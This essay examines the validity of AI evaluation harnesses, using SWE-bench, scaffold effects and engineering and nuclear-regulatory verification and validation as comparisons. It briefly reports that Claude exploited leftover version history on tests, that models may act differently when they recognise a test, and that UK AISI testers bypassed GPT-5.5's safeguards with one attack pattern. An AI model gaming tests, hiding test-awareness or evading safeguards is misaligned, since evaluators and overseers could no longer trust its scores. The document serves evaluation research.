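# Are AI evaluation harnesses still valid for the systems they test?

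## What is an evaluation harness, and what does it take for granted?

An evaluation harness is the setup around an AI system that lets it attempt test tasks and turns its attempts into scores. It includes the prompts that present each task, the tools the system may use, the computer environment it works in, the limits on its effort, and the scorer. The result is usually one number, such as the share of tasks solved, which developers, regulators and buyers use to compare models or to judge whether one is safe to release. Each part carries a modelling assumption, something its designers take to be true of the systems under test without checking it every time. For instance, whoever sets a time limit assumes that a system able to do the task will finish within it. These assumptions can become false within a year as new models are released.

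Evaluators share tasks as benchmarks, which are fixed collections that anyone can run. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best documented, is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in 2024 with the creators of SWE-bench, a larger collection. It is no longer a good measure of the strongest models, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. But it is still a useful example because its parts are simple and public.

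### One task from start to finish

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. A user reported that its `kernS` function, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. SymPy's developers repaired the function and added a test for the bug. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents this as an example of a good task. The AI system gets the user's report and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair without seeing the test.

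The harness relies on the bug report in the task text to contain everything a solver needs. Here it does, since it includes the failing input and the error message. Another task, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, is much less fair. Its report says that the library ignores an option called `copy`, but the hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning in exact words, which the developers settled in a discussion that the AI system can't see. When OpenAI asked 93 programmers to screen 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, they flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions. The harness also relies on the model not having already seen the answer, which is doubtful when both the bug and the repair have been on the public internet for years.

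Another assumption is that the test environment works properly and does not leak the answer. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how this independent research group runs the benchmark. It runs each task in a bare Linux container, a sealed-off virtual computer, without network access. It leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. It also deletes the part of the project's version history that comes after the user's report, because that part contains the human repair. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading version history left over from earlier attempts.

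The model then receives a prompt and some tools. Epoch AI's prompt describes the problem, the tools and the budget, and tells the model not to change the tests. One tool runs commands and two edit files, in formats that match those of Anthropic and OpenAI. That choice is reasonable, and it reflects an assumption that the tools have to suit the model. Tool designers often learn what suits a model by watching it fail. When Anthropic built an agent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found that models sometimes got relative file paths wrong after changing directory, so it made the editing tool require full paths.

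Next, a part of the harness called the scaffold runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and adds the output to the conversation, and the model reads the conversation before writing its next command. In a typical run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked through the files, wrote a script to reproduce the bug, ran it, changed the source code, ran the script again and submitted after 12 steps. Other runs took more than 100 steps. This design assumes that the loop keeps what the model will need later. On long tasks, the conversation outgrows what a model can read at once, so the scaffold has to shorten it (engineers call this compaction) or wipe it and restart from notes. Anthropic built such restarts into one harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "context anxiety", a tendency to wrap up early as it neared that limit, and compaction alone did not fix it. A later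 model without that tendency would still go through the restarts in that harness, which add delay and expense.

Harnesses set limits that end a run if the model doesn't end it first. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, has separate limits for messages, tokens (words or pieces of words), time and cost, according to the institute's documentation. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new reading and writing, plus 20 million of text that the model's provider has already processed and stored. Once the model passes either limit, it must submit whatever it has. Token use grows faster than the number of steps because each step resends the whole conversation. If each step adds $t$ tokens, then $n$ steps use roughly $tn^2/2$ tokens, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples token use.

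The assumption is that the limit is high enough, which seems true for this benchmark. Epoch AI has seen models reach the limit only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. But the assumption fails elsewhere. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test on a simulated computer network in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million.

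Finally, the scorer applies the model's changes and runs two groups of tests. One group failed before the human repair and should now pass. The other passed all along and should still pass, which checks that the changes haven't broken something else. For `kernS`, the new test checks that the function returns the right formula for the reported input. This scoring method assumes that passing means the task is solved and failing means it is unsolved. OpenAI's reviewers judged that both assumptions held for this task, though a patch that handled only this one expression would also pass the new test. But across the original collection, they flagged 61.1% of tasks for tests that might reject a valid repair.

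All of these steps also rest on the assumption that the model behaves in the test as it would outside it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of governments that includes the US, the UK and Japan, warns that a model's behaviour may change when something in the input suggests a test. A model may recognise the test without mentioning it.

### From passes to a percentage

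Models do not give the same answer every time, so evaluators repeat each task. If a system solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, called pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. Its chance of succeeding on all $k$ attempts, called pass^k, is $p^k$. With $p = 0.75$ and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%. Pass@k suits someone who can check several candidate repairs and keep one that works, while a company whose customers expect the product to work every time should use pass^k.

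These formulas assume that attempts are independent. Anthropic points out that a shared fault, such as too little memory, can make many attempts fail together. When that happens, extra attempts add less information than they appear to.

The headline number is normally the average over tasks. For a model that solves 80% of Epoch AI's 484 tasks, the textbook standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 484}$, or 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.6 points either way. That calculation treats the tasks as independent draws from the kind of work the score is supposed to represent. The tasks come from just 12 Python projects, so the true uncertainty about programming in general is surely larger. Better statistics help with part of this, though no formula for sampling error can detect scoring mistakes. NIST, the US standards agency, applied a richer class of statistical models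 to results from 22 language models and found that in many cases this approach measured the uncertainty more precisely than current methods do.

### From answering questions to taking actions

Much of this machinery is fairly new. Earlier tests mostly asked a model one question at a time and graded each answer, and the harness was little more than a template. GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, still works this way. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and sampling settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for a test that small.

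An agent, a model that acts over many steps with tools, depends far more on its surroundings. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone moves the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models under three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks and found that Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder tasks varied by 28 points between scaffolds. That figure leaves out runs affected by a software fault. Counting every errored run as a failure halves it to 14, and one scaffold also had a different set of tools, so 28 is best read as the high end. Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder tasks, with the faulty runs left out, the strongest Claude model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds.

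Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters relative to the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the harness often matters more on long tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another when they used the same scaffold, while changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite across 54 benchmarks, where the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses.

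The two results conflict less than they seem to. Shi and colleagues included models as small as GPT-5-nano, which widens the differences between models, and ran each model under only two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar strength. So a reader can probably trust a large gap between a weak model and a strong one under almost any competent harness. A gap of a few points between two leading models means little unless both used the same harness, and perhaps not much even then.

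### Three claims, three harnesses

Which harness is right depends on what the score is for. OpenAI's playbook separates three kinds of claim. (It leaves aside whether a model tends to misbehave, which it does not try to resolve.)

Some scores are meant to show the best a system can do, which is what matters when the concern is a dangerous ability. Drawing out that performance, which evaluators call elicitation, requires the strongest credible setup: the tools, scaffold and budget that a capable user would bring. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in its simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, so a harness without it would have understated the model's ability. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the report should call it a lower bound.

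Other scores are meant to show which of two systems is better. For these, the evaluator fixes the tasks, scoring and budget, and uses one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, runs every model under identical code for this reason. It avoids commercial products such as Claude Code because they change between releases, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce. Epoch AI reports that scores rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. It re-ran key models, and its main chart now leaves out the older results.

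A shared harness could still favour one company's models. In Starace's experiment, the scaffold that split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater beat the simple loop on harder tasks for Claude models but not for the GPT and Gemini models. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness, which deserves some caution for the same reason.

The third claim is that a model's safeguards, such as filters and refusals, withstand attempts to misuse it. Testing this requires the strongest attack that the adversary in question could credibly mount. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had supplied, and they built a custom harness to carry the pattern from one turn to the next. A tester who only typed in hostile questions could have supported a much narrower claim, that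 the safeguards resist simple prompting. Giving testers more resources than the adversary would have makes a threat look more likely or more severe than it is.

### A wrong score looks like any other

Engineers who write programs to simulate physical systems, such as a reactor in an accident, distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a tool does what its specification says, for example that the scorer runs the right tests and that the limit takes effect where it should. Validation checks, against evidence from the world, that the tool's output is accurate enough for a stated use. The scikit-learn task shows the difference, since its test can run exactly as written and still reject good repairs.

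Context of use is the question the output will help to answer and the role that output plays in the decision. NAAIMES tells evaluators to settle the purpose first. Range of applicability is the set of conditions under which the tool has been shown to work. For a harness, those conditions include the abilities and tendencies of the models it tests, which change with every release.

Some faults, such as a missing file, stop the run, but a harness used outside its range usually runs to the end and prints a score on the same scale as before. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the benchmark CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found problems including a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs and a move to a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Epoch AI found a less visible fault while testing an open model, GPT-OSS, through different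 hosting services. On one route, the setting for how hard the model should reason never reached it, and all three levels gave the same performance. Testing only one level would have produced a plausible score and no warning.

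## What does it mean to verify and validate such a tool?

The reasoning setting never reached GPT-OSS, which was a verification fault. Correcting it gives the score that Epoch AI intended. Validation means checking whether that score is accurate enough for a particular decision, and engineers who simulate physical systems have the most developed methods for this.

For simulations, Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, define the terms more exactly. Verification measures how far a result is from the exact solution of the program's own equations, and validation measures how far those equations are from nature. Roache (2008), in *Validation*, further divides verification into code verification and solution verification. Code verification looks for mistakes in the program. A programmer picks an exact solution, works backwards to the problem it solves, and runs the code on finer and finer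 grids (the sets of points where the program calculates the flow). With a typical second-order method, halving the spacing should cut the error to about a quarter, and a coding mistake usually spoils that pattern. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular run whose exact answer is unknown, based on how much the result still changes as the grid gets finer.

A program can pass both checks and still be useless because its equations are wrong. Pereira, Grinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Verification and Validation*, simulated a vortex that breaks up into turbulence. With their coarsest model, the numerical uncertainty in the flow's energy stayed under 3.3% for most of the run, so the program was solving the model's equations well. But that model predicts too much turbulence at the start and drains the energy too fast, errors that verification alone could not have revealed.

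### Measuring a model's error

The *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and usually called V&V 20, sets out a procedure for measuring a model's error. It covers fluids and heat, but the arithmetic suits any tool whose result can be compared with a measurement.

Call the tool's result $S$ and the measured value $D$. The comparison error is

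$$E = S - D$$

It is tempting to read $E$ as the model's error, but other errors get into it. Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, lists them. The simulation has an error from its inputs, such as a material property that nobody knows exactly, and a numerical error. The measurement has an error too. The true value appears in both $S$ and $D$, so it cancels when one subtracts them, leaving

$$E = \delta_{model} + (\delta_{input} + \delta_{num} - \delta_D)$$

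Nobody knows the errors in the brackets, but engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be. V&V 20 expresses these estimates as standard uncertainties, which are roughly standard deviations. If the three are independent, they combine into the validation uncertainty:

$$u = \sqrt{u_{num}^2 + u_{input}^2 + u_D^2}$$

The model's own error then probably lies within $E \pm u$. Reaching 95% confidence requires a wider interval, about twice as wide if the errors follow a bell curve.

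Coleman's example is the temperature of a fluid leaving a device that cools it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the simulation gives 63.0°C and the thermometer reads 60.0°C, so $E$ is 3.0 degrees. If the numerical, input and measurement uncertainties are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 degrees, then $u = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25}$, or about 0.7. The model probably overestimates the temperature by between 2.3 and 3.7 degrees.

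If a thermometer with an uncertainty of 5 degrees also read 60.0°C, $E$ would still be 3.0, but $u$ would rise to about 5.0. The model's error could then be anywhere from 2 degrees too cold to 8 degrees too hot. These data are too noisy to validate the model or to show that it is wrong. A better simulation would not help, because $u$ would stay at about 5.0 even with no numerical error.

Real cases are messier. Flow past a round cylinder is a standard test problem, but when Pereira and colleagues collected published simulations of one such flow, the drag coefficient (a scaled measure of the force on the cylinder) ranged from 0.6 to 1.8. The measured value is 0.98, with an uncertainty of about 1%. They then ran their own model at several settings, which differ in how much of the turbulence the program calculates directly rather than approximates. Here $E$ and $u$ are percentages of the measured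 value.

| Share of turbulent energy approximated | Simulated drag coefficient | $E$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | +27.1% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 1.04 | +5.7% | 32.2% |
| 25% | 0.93 | −5.4% | 3.9% |

At the first setting, the model's drag is clearly too high, by about 27%. The 50% setting looks much better, but its error could be anywhere from −27% to +38%. Around this setting, the program is only beginning to capture the motions that drive the flow, which makes the result very sensitive to numerical error. The 25% setting misses by about the same amount with far less noise, so its drag is probably between 1.5% and 9.3% too low.

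Calling a model valid whenever $E$ is smaller than $u$ would therefore pass the 50% setting and fail the 25% one, which is backwards. It would also reward noisy work. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) explains that the procedure estimates the error rather than giving a pass or fail. Whether the error is small enough is a separate decision.

Close matches deserve the same suspicion. At the 25% setting, the model predicted a fluctuating sideways force of 0.095, and the measured value was 0.096. The difference is only 1.1%, but the validation uncertainty is 55.9%, so the match proves very little. The measurement uncertainty was about 4%, so nearly all of the validation uncertainty came from the simulation.

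### Where a tool was tested and where people use it

V&V 20 covers only conditions under which someone has run the experiment. Most uses of a simulation involve other conditions, since people who could easily run the experiment would have less need to simulate it. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module, calls the tested conditions the validation domain and the conditions of use the intended use domain. For example, a city that wants to plan for rush hour learns little from checking its traffic model against data from a quiet Sunday morning.

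Roy and Oberkampf show how an engineer might bridge the gap, using hypothetical data for a nozzle that produces thrust. Experiments at five pressures, evenly spaced from 1 to 3 megapascals (MPa), find disagreements between model and measurement of 23.0, 25.0, 24.0, 26.2 and 28.8 newtons. The engineer wants to know the error at 6 MPa. Roy and Oberkampf fit a straight line, where $p$ is the pressure in MPa:

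$$\text{error} = 20.28 + 2.56p$$

At 6 MPa this gives 35.6 newtons. But a parabola fits the same five points about as well:

$$\text{error} = 24.68 - 2.47p + 1.257p^2$$

Between 1 and 3 MPa, the two curves never differ by more than 0.63 newtons, which is less than the typical scatter of the points. At 6 MPa the parabola gives 55.1 newtons, almost 20 more than the line.

Roy and Oberkampf do add a safety margin. The 95% prediction interval around their line is 9.7 newtons at 6 MPa, so they set the model's uncertainty at 45.3 newtons. The parabola's value still falls outside that, because the margin accounts for scatter around a straight line but not for the possibility that the trend curves. The same calculation for the parabola gives a margin of about 78 newtons, which probably better reflects how little we can learn about 6 MPa from these five points.

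Instead of extrapolating, the engineer could run more experiments, which is the best option where affordable, or tune the model until it matches the data. Engineers call this tuning "calibration", and Roache insists that it does not count as validation. A tuned model is expected to match the measurements used to tune it, so engineers still have to test it against new ones.

Interpolating a model's error between tested points is usually safer than extrapolating it beyond them. Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus (2025), in *Validation Tools for the Assessment of Modelling Errors*, tried interpolation on an airfoil measured at nine angles between −1° and 9°. They fitted curves to the model's error at six angles, then compared the curves' estimates for the other three with the errors calculated directly from the measurements. All three lie inside the tested range, so even a perfect match would be weak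 evidence about the curves' accuracy at 15°.

Engineers can plot the range of pressures and angles that their tests cover because both are numbers. There are no agreed dimensions for describing the abilities and habits of AI systems, so the limits of a harness's range are much harder to find.

### What the theory of testing people adds

No instrument measures mathematical reasoning the way a thermometer measures temperature, so a harness meant to measure it has no obvious $D$. Designers of intelligence tests have faced this problem for more than a century. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies those designers' ideas to AI.

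They distinguish a criterion, which can be observed directly, from a construct, which is abstract and has to be inferred. Accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. Suppose an AI system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that it can also answer the textbook questions is a fairly small step, since the two kinds of problem draw on related techniques. Claiming that it reasons like a human expert is a much larger step, because human reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems hardly test.

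Predictive validity is the extent to which a score predicts a later outcome. An employer could check a hiring test by comparing applicants' scores with their performance a year into the job. This check most closely resembles the V&V 20 comparison, with the later outcome in place of $D$.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures all of the intended quality and nothing else. The evidence for it is indirect. Scores should correlate more strongly with other measures of the same quality than with measures of different ones. The scikit-learn task in SWE-bench measures more than the intended quality, because passing it depends on guessing the wording of a warning. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend a check from exam design that can catch some faults of this kind. Evaluators look for tasks on which success is weakly or negatively correlated with success on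 the rest of the benchmark. A faulty answer key or a leaked answer could cause that pattern.

A test can have predictive validity without much construct validity, but its predictions are then fragile. Olympiad scores might predict how useful a model is to engineers only because the models that were good at one have so far been good at the other. A developer who trained a model heavily on olympiad problems could raise its score without making it more useful, and the score would then be a worse predictor. Salaudeen and colleagues describe this danger as teaching to the test.

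Salaudeen and colleagues hold that validity depends on the claim someone makes from a score and on how people will use the score. A score of 15 out of 20 on the olympiad problems supports the textbook claim fairly well and the expert-reasoning claim badly, so it makes little sense to call the problems themselves valid or invalid. Several professional bodies in educational and psychological testing share this view, though Salaudeen and colleagues also cite Borsboom and colleagues (2004) for a different one. Tying validity to the claim is useful in practice because a benchmark that fails as a measure of reasoning can still support a narrower claim.

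### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Some scientists object to the word "validation" because they think it implies something impossible. Rykiel (1996) found that some ecologists considered validation essential and others considered it impossible. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) is the best-known case against it. The paper discusses models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including work on a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

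Their first premise is that one can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. Proofs in mathematics and logic are closed in this sense, and so are some parts of a computer program.

They then argue that models of nature are never closed. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water moves through each block of rock. Geologists can measure this only in some places, and usually on a much smaller scale than the model's blocks. The measurements also rely on assumptions. For example, geochemists often assume minerals have reached chemical equilibrium with the surrounding fluid, although many rocks contain evidence that they have not.

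Because of these extra assumptions, a mismatch between model and data often does not show which assumption is wrong. A match can be even harder to interpret, since different models can give the same output and two errors can cancel. Pereira and colleagues found such a cancellation when simulating the flow behind their cylinder. One of their coarser settings seemed to predict the length of the reversed-flow region better than finer settings did. But differences between the simulated and real incoming flow were shortening that region, while the model's own error was lengthening it. They could tell by comparing runs at many settings.

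A correct model's predictions will match the data, but matching predictions don't prove that the model is correct. Oreskes and colleagues imagine an author who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the author at home revising can't conclude that it is raining, because the author may have decided to work despite good weather.

So they conclude that data can confirm a model to a degree, and more strongly when the model matches many varied observations, but can never validate it. They also doubt that a model's past accuracy makes its future predictions reliable. They cite a review of five studies that checked models' past forecasts and found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or the system had later changed unexpectedly.

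Engineers usually reply that nobody was trying to prove a model true. The common definition of validation, which Roache quotes, refers to the "degree" to which a model is accurate "from the perspective of the intended uses", and a degree can be measured. *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation Illustrated with Earthquake Phenomenology* (2007) answers Oreskes and colleagues directly. It compares their claim with mathematical results implying that most complex systems are unpredictable, says that such sweeping statements have basically no practical value, and proposes that validation is possible to some degree. Judged by intended use, the 25% setting of the cylinder model is probably good enough for someone who needs the drag within 10% at that flow speed, and not for someone who needs it within 1%.

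Engineers disagree about how much validation should include. Some want validators to set the acceptable error in advance. Roache would leave that to a later step, since agreement within 5% may suit one project and not another. He also thinks a validation exercise doesn't need a specific use, and points out that modellers in 2008 could still learn from flow measurements published in 1985. But someone has to set the acceptable error before anyone relies on the tool, often a regulator in safety cases.

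Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply in their notes, where they say that more than one model can fit the data even when the claim is limited to a single site and a narrow range of conditions. They also worry that if the data are too uncertain to reach the desired accuracy, the people in charge may relax the requirement to something the model can meet. Calling the model "adequate" for a regulation also doesn't show that the regulation itself is adequate.

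The engineers' reply works well when the tests cover the intended use. Someone who needs the drag on a similar cylinder at a similar speed can rely on the measured error without settling whether the model is true in some deeper sense. In that case the dispute is mostly about a word, and the terms that Oreskes and colleagues prefer, such as a good, fair or poor fit, express an idea similar to $E \pm u$. The reply is much weaker for a waste repository, because no experiment can last as long as the waste stays dangerous. Models that agree on every measurement so far may still disagree on later ones, as the line and the parabola do at 6 MPa.

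Oreskes and colleagues expected their argument to apply to many AI models too. For evaluation harnesses, the failed forecasts are probably the more useful warning. A groundwater model may go wrong because the climate shifts over decades, but new AI systems can, within months, change what a harness has to measure.

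## How do nuclear regulators decide whether a simulation code is fit for use?

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides how much error a simulation of a reactor accident may contain. Engineers can't break the largest pipe in a working power station to see whether the plant would survive, so the companies that design and run reactors simulate the accident with programs called codes. The NRC decides whether to rely on these codes.

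Loss of coolant has shaped these codes more than any other accident. Water normally carries heat away from the fuel, which sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If a pipe breaks, the water escapes or boils away, while radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel even after the reactor shuts down. An emergency system must then supply fresh water before the cladding gets too hot.

A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.46, requires companies to calculate how well a plant's emergency core cooling system would work. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), contains the text in force in July 2026. Companies must simulate pipe breaks of many sizes and in many places, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe. The calculated cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C),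 and oxidation may not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. Other limits cover hydrogen, the shape of the core and long-term cooling. Because these limits apply to calculated values, a plant can fall out of compliance when someone corrects an error in a code, even if nothing at the plant has changed.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) judge simulation codes using *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), section 15.0.2 of the NRC's standard review plan. Regulatory Guide 1.203, also published in 2005, gives companies the matching advice. Both are guidance, so a company may propose another method. The staff review an "evaluation model", which includes the code, its assumptions, the chosen parameter values and the procedures for preparing input and handling output. The review covers all of these parts because any of them can change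 the result, just as the parts of an AI evaluation harness other than its scorer can.

### Deciding what the code has to get right

The company begins by describing the accident, from the state of the plant beforehand to the last phase. It also chooses "figures of merit", the outputs on which the NRC will judge the result, such as the peak cladding temperature. Then it lists the physical phenomena involved and ranks them by how strongly they affect those outputs, often in a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT). The first ranking can rely heavily on expert opinion, and the NRC warns that it can be subjective, so the company should revise it as results come in from experiments and calculations.

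The ranking determines how good each part of the code has to be. A high-ranked phenomenon needs an accurate model and detailed tests, while a rougher model is enough for a minor one. When a pump shuts off in a pressurised-water reactor, only a few things may matter, such as friction and heat transfer along the pipe walls and how long the pump keeps spinning. A large pipe break involves many more phenomena over a much wider range of conditions, so a ranking made for one accident does not apply to another, even when the same code simulates both.

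Nobody models or tests a phenomenon that is missing from the list, so serious mistakes are easiest to miss at this step. NRC reviewers may run their own calculations to check whether the company has ranked something too low. These calculations guard well against a wrong ranking, but probably less well against an effect that neither side has thought of.

### Checking each model over its full range

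Reactor codes combine two kinds of equation. Field equations express the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and they hold under a very wide range of conditions. There are more unknowns than field equations, so programmers add closure relationships to supply the missing quantities. These often come from fitting curves to experiments, and they usually hold over a much narrower range of conditions.

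The NRC gives the example of Newton's law of cooling, in which the heat flowing from a surface into a fluid is proportional to the difference in temperature:

$$q = h\,(T_{surface} - T_{fluid})$$

Newton's law of cooling leaves out radiated heat, which rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. A surface at 1,200°C radiates about 36 times as much heat as it would at 330°C, close to the cladding's normal temperature. A code that relied on Newton's law alone could therefore be accurate in normal operation but inaccurate in the accident it was meant to simulate, even though its field equations were correct. So reviewers check that every closure relationship is valid over all the conditions the accident would produce.

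Regulators also check that the code is detailed enough for the question. A model that treats flow as one-dimensional can't show whether hot water is lying on top of cold water in a horizontal pipe, because it has only one temperature at each point along the pipe.

The company then has to compare the code with experiments. Separate effects tests isolate one phenomenon, such as heat transfer from a hot rod to steam, and show how uncertain that part of the code is. Integral effects tests use a larger rig in which many phenomena interact. The NRC requires both because individually accurate models may still interact wrongly, and a good overall result may hide a bad model. Where possible, the company also compares the code with exact mathematical solutions, which is the code verification that Roache described.

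The NRC normally accepts records from real power plants only as supporting evidence, because plants rarely have enough instruments to show which part of a code was right or wrong.

### From the test rig to the plant

Integral tests usually take place in rigs smaller than a power plant. To carry the results across, engineers compare the rig and the plant using ratios that have no units. Two standard ones, for fluid moving at speed $v$ through a pipe of diameter $d$, are the Reynolds number and the Froude number:

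$$Re = \frac{vd}{\nu} \qquad Fr = \frac{v}{\sqrt{gd}}$$

Here $\nu$ is the fluid's viscosity and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The Reynolds number governs friction and turbulence. The Froude number compares the speed of the flow with the pull of gravity, which matters when steam and water separate into layers. If one of these ratios is the same in the rig and the plant, the behaviour it governs should be similar at both sizes.

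Matching every ratio is rarely possible. Suppose the rig's pipe is a tenth as wide as the plant's and carries the same fluid. Matching the plant's Reynolds number requires ten times the plant's flow speed, but matching its Froude number requires only about a third of that speed. The NRC accepts that a perfect match is difficult, if not impossible. Engineers therefore preserve the ratios that govern the most important phenomena and estimate the errors that the other mismatches cause, which they call scaling distortions. The narrow pipe, for instance, has ten times as much wall area per litre of water, so heat stored in the metal would affect the water far more than it would in the plant.

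The NRC also wants the experiments to be varied enough that their range, measured in these ratios, covers the plant's expected behaviour. A plant many times larger than any rig can then fall inside the tested range, so engineers can interpolate instead of extrapolating.

### Comparing the uncertainty with the margin

V&V 20 does not specify how much error is acceptable. The NRC requires the total uncertainty to be smaller than the margin between the calculated result and the safety limit.

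Suppose, with invented numbers, that a code predicts a peak cladding temperature of 1,950°F, which is 250°F below the limit. If the uncertainty from the code is 150°F, the uncertainty about the state of the plant is 100°F, and the two are independent, the combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{150^2 + 100^2}$, or about 180°F. This is smaller than the margin, so the calculation passes. If the uncertainty from the code were 250°F, the combined uncertainty would be about 270°F and the same prediction would fail.

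The uncertainty from the code includes errors in its models, in scaling and in how the user divides the plant into blocks for the calculation. The uncertainty about the plant includes conditions such as its power level when the accident begins. For these conditions, a company may sometimes assume the worst permitted value instead of estimating a range. The NRC also tells reviewers to exclude experiments whose measurements are too uncertain for the purpose.

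To do this for a whole accident, the agency developed a method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty, or CSAU. It normally includes a ranking of phenomena so that engineers can concentrate on the few that dominate the result. They estimate how uncertain each one is, calculate how much it could change the peak temperature, and combine the contributions into a single statement of uncertainty to compare with the legal limits. The NRC has demonstrated CSAU on large pipe breaks and on an accident in which a boiling-water reactor fails to shut down. It may also accept other methods.

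Companies can avoid some of this work by using pessimistic assumptions. Appendix K, an older option for loss-of-coolant accidents, prescribes features meant to make the result worse than reality and does not require an estimate of the code's uncertainty. For most other accidents, the NRC asks only for "suitably conservative" inputs. But this approach relies on every important effect pushing the result in the direction that engineers expect.

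### Rules against false confidence

A company could carry out all of these steps and still fool itself. Several of the NRC's rules seem designed to prevent that.

One requirement is that every test must use the same frozen version of the evaluation model, the version the company submitted. Otherwise, a company might fix the code after a bad result and keep good results from an earlier version, without knowing whether the fixed code would still produce them. The agency warns that even small changes can have unexpected effects on results. A company that wants to rely on tests of another version must justify each case.

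Engineers must also use the same settings in testing as they use to simulate the plant. Reactor codes have many options, such as which formula to use for a given type of flow. If engineers could pick the best options for each experiment, the code would look more accurate than it will be when they simulate a real plant and have no measurement to guide the choice. The user manual must also specify which options are acceptable for each kind of accident.

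The code must also stop with an error message if the user leaves out a required value or enters one outside the accepted range, unless an independent reviewer checks the inputs instead. Most AI evaluation harnesses have no comparable check on the abilities of the system under test. Even in a reactor code, this check works only for quantities that someone thought to limit.

The hardest problem is errors that cancel each other out. Pereira and colleagues found such a case in the flow behind a cylinder. The NRC gives an example from reflood, the phase after a large pipe break when emergency water refills the core and cools the fuel. A code predicted the peak cladding temperature well but did not accurately predict how much of the core's volume was steam. Steam removes heat much less effectively than water, so this error should have made the predicted temperature wrong too, and something else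 in the calculation must have offset it.

Such a match can disappear when conditions change. Suppose that in a test rig, an error in steam content adds 100 degrees to the predicted temperature and another error subtracts 100. In the plant, the first might add 150 and the second subtract only 60, leaving a 90-degree error that the test didn't reveal. The NRC notes that these canceling errors often result from tuning a code to match an integral test. The agency wants evidence that a model gets "the right answer for the right reasons", so companies have to compare the code's predictions with every important variable that the experimenters measured, including those with no legal limit.

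Reviewers record the result in a safety evaluation report, which must list any restrictions on the model's use and any areas they did not review. The company must also include these restrictions, including any limits on the code's range of applicability, in its own description of the model, because they are not legally enforceable otherwise.

### Changes and errors after approval

A model frozen for a review can be changed afterwards, and a full review of every correction would be wasteful. The NRC adjusts the depth of each review to how novel the change is, how complex the accident is, how pessimistic the model is and how much the plant has changed.

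If a company corrects a simple formula for drag, it may only need to repeat the tests that involve drag, plus a selection of others to check that their results haven't changed. It would need an extensive review if it replaced a model that treats steam and water as a mixture at one temperature with one that tracks them separately. A very pessimistic model can justify less testing, but the company has to show that the model is pessimistic as a whole, because an overly optimistic part of the code can offset cautious assumptions about heat transfer. Most new equipment keeps a plant within the model's approved range, though a new fuel bundle design may not.

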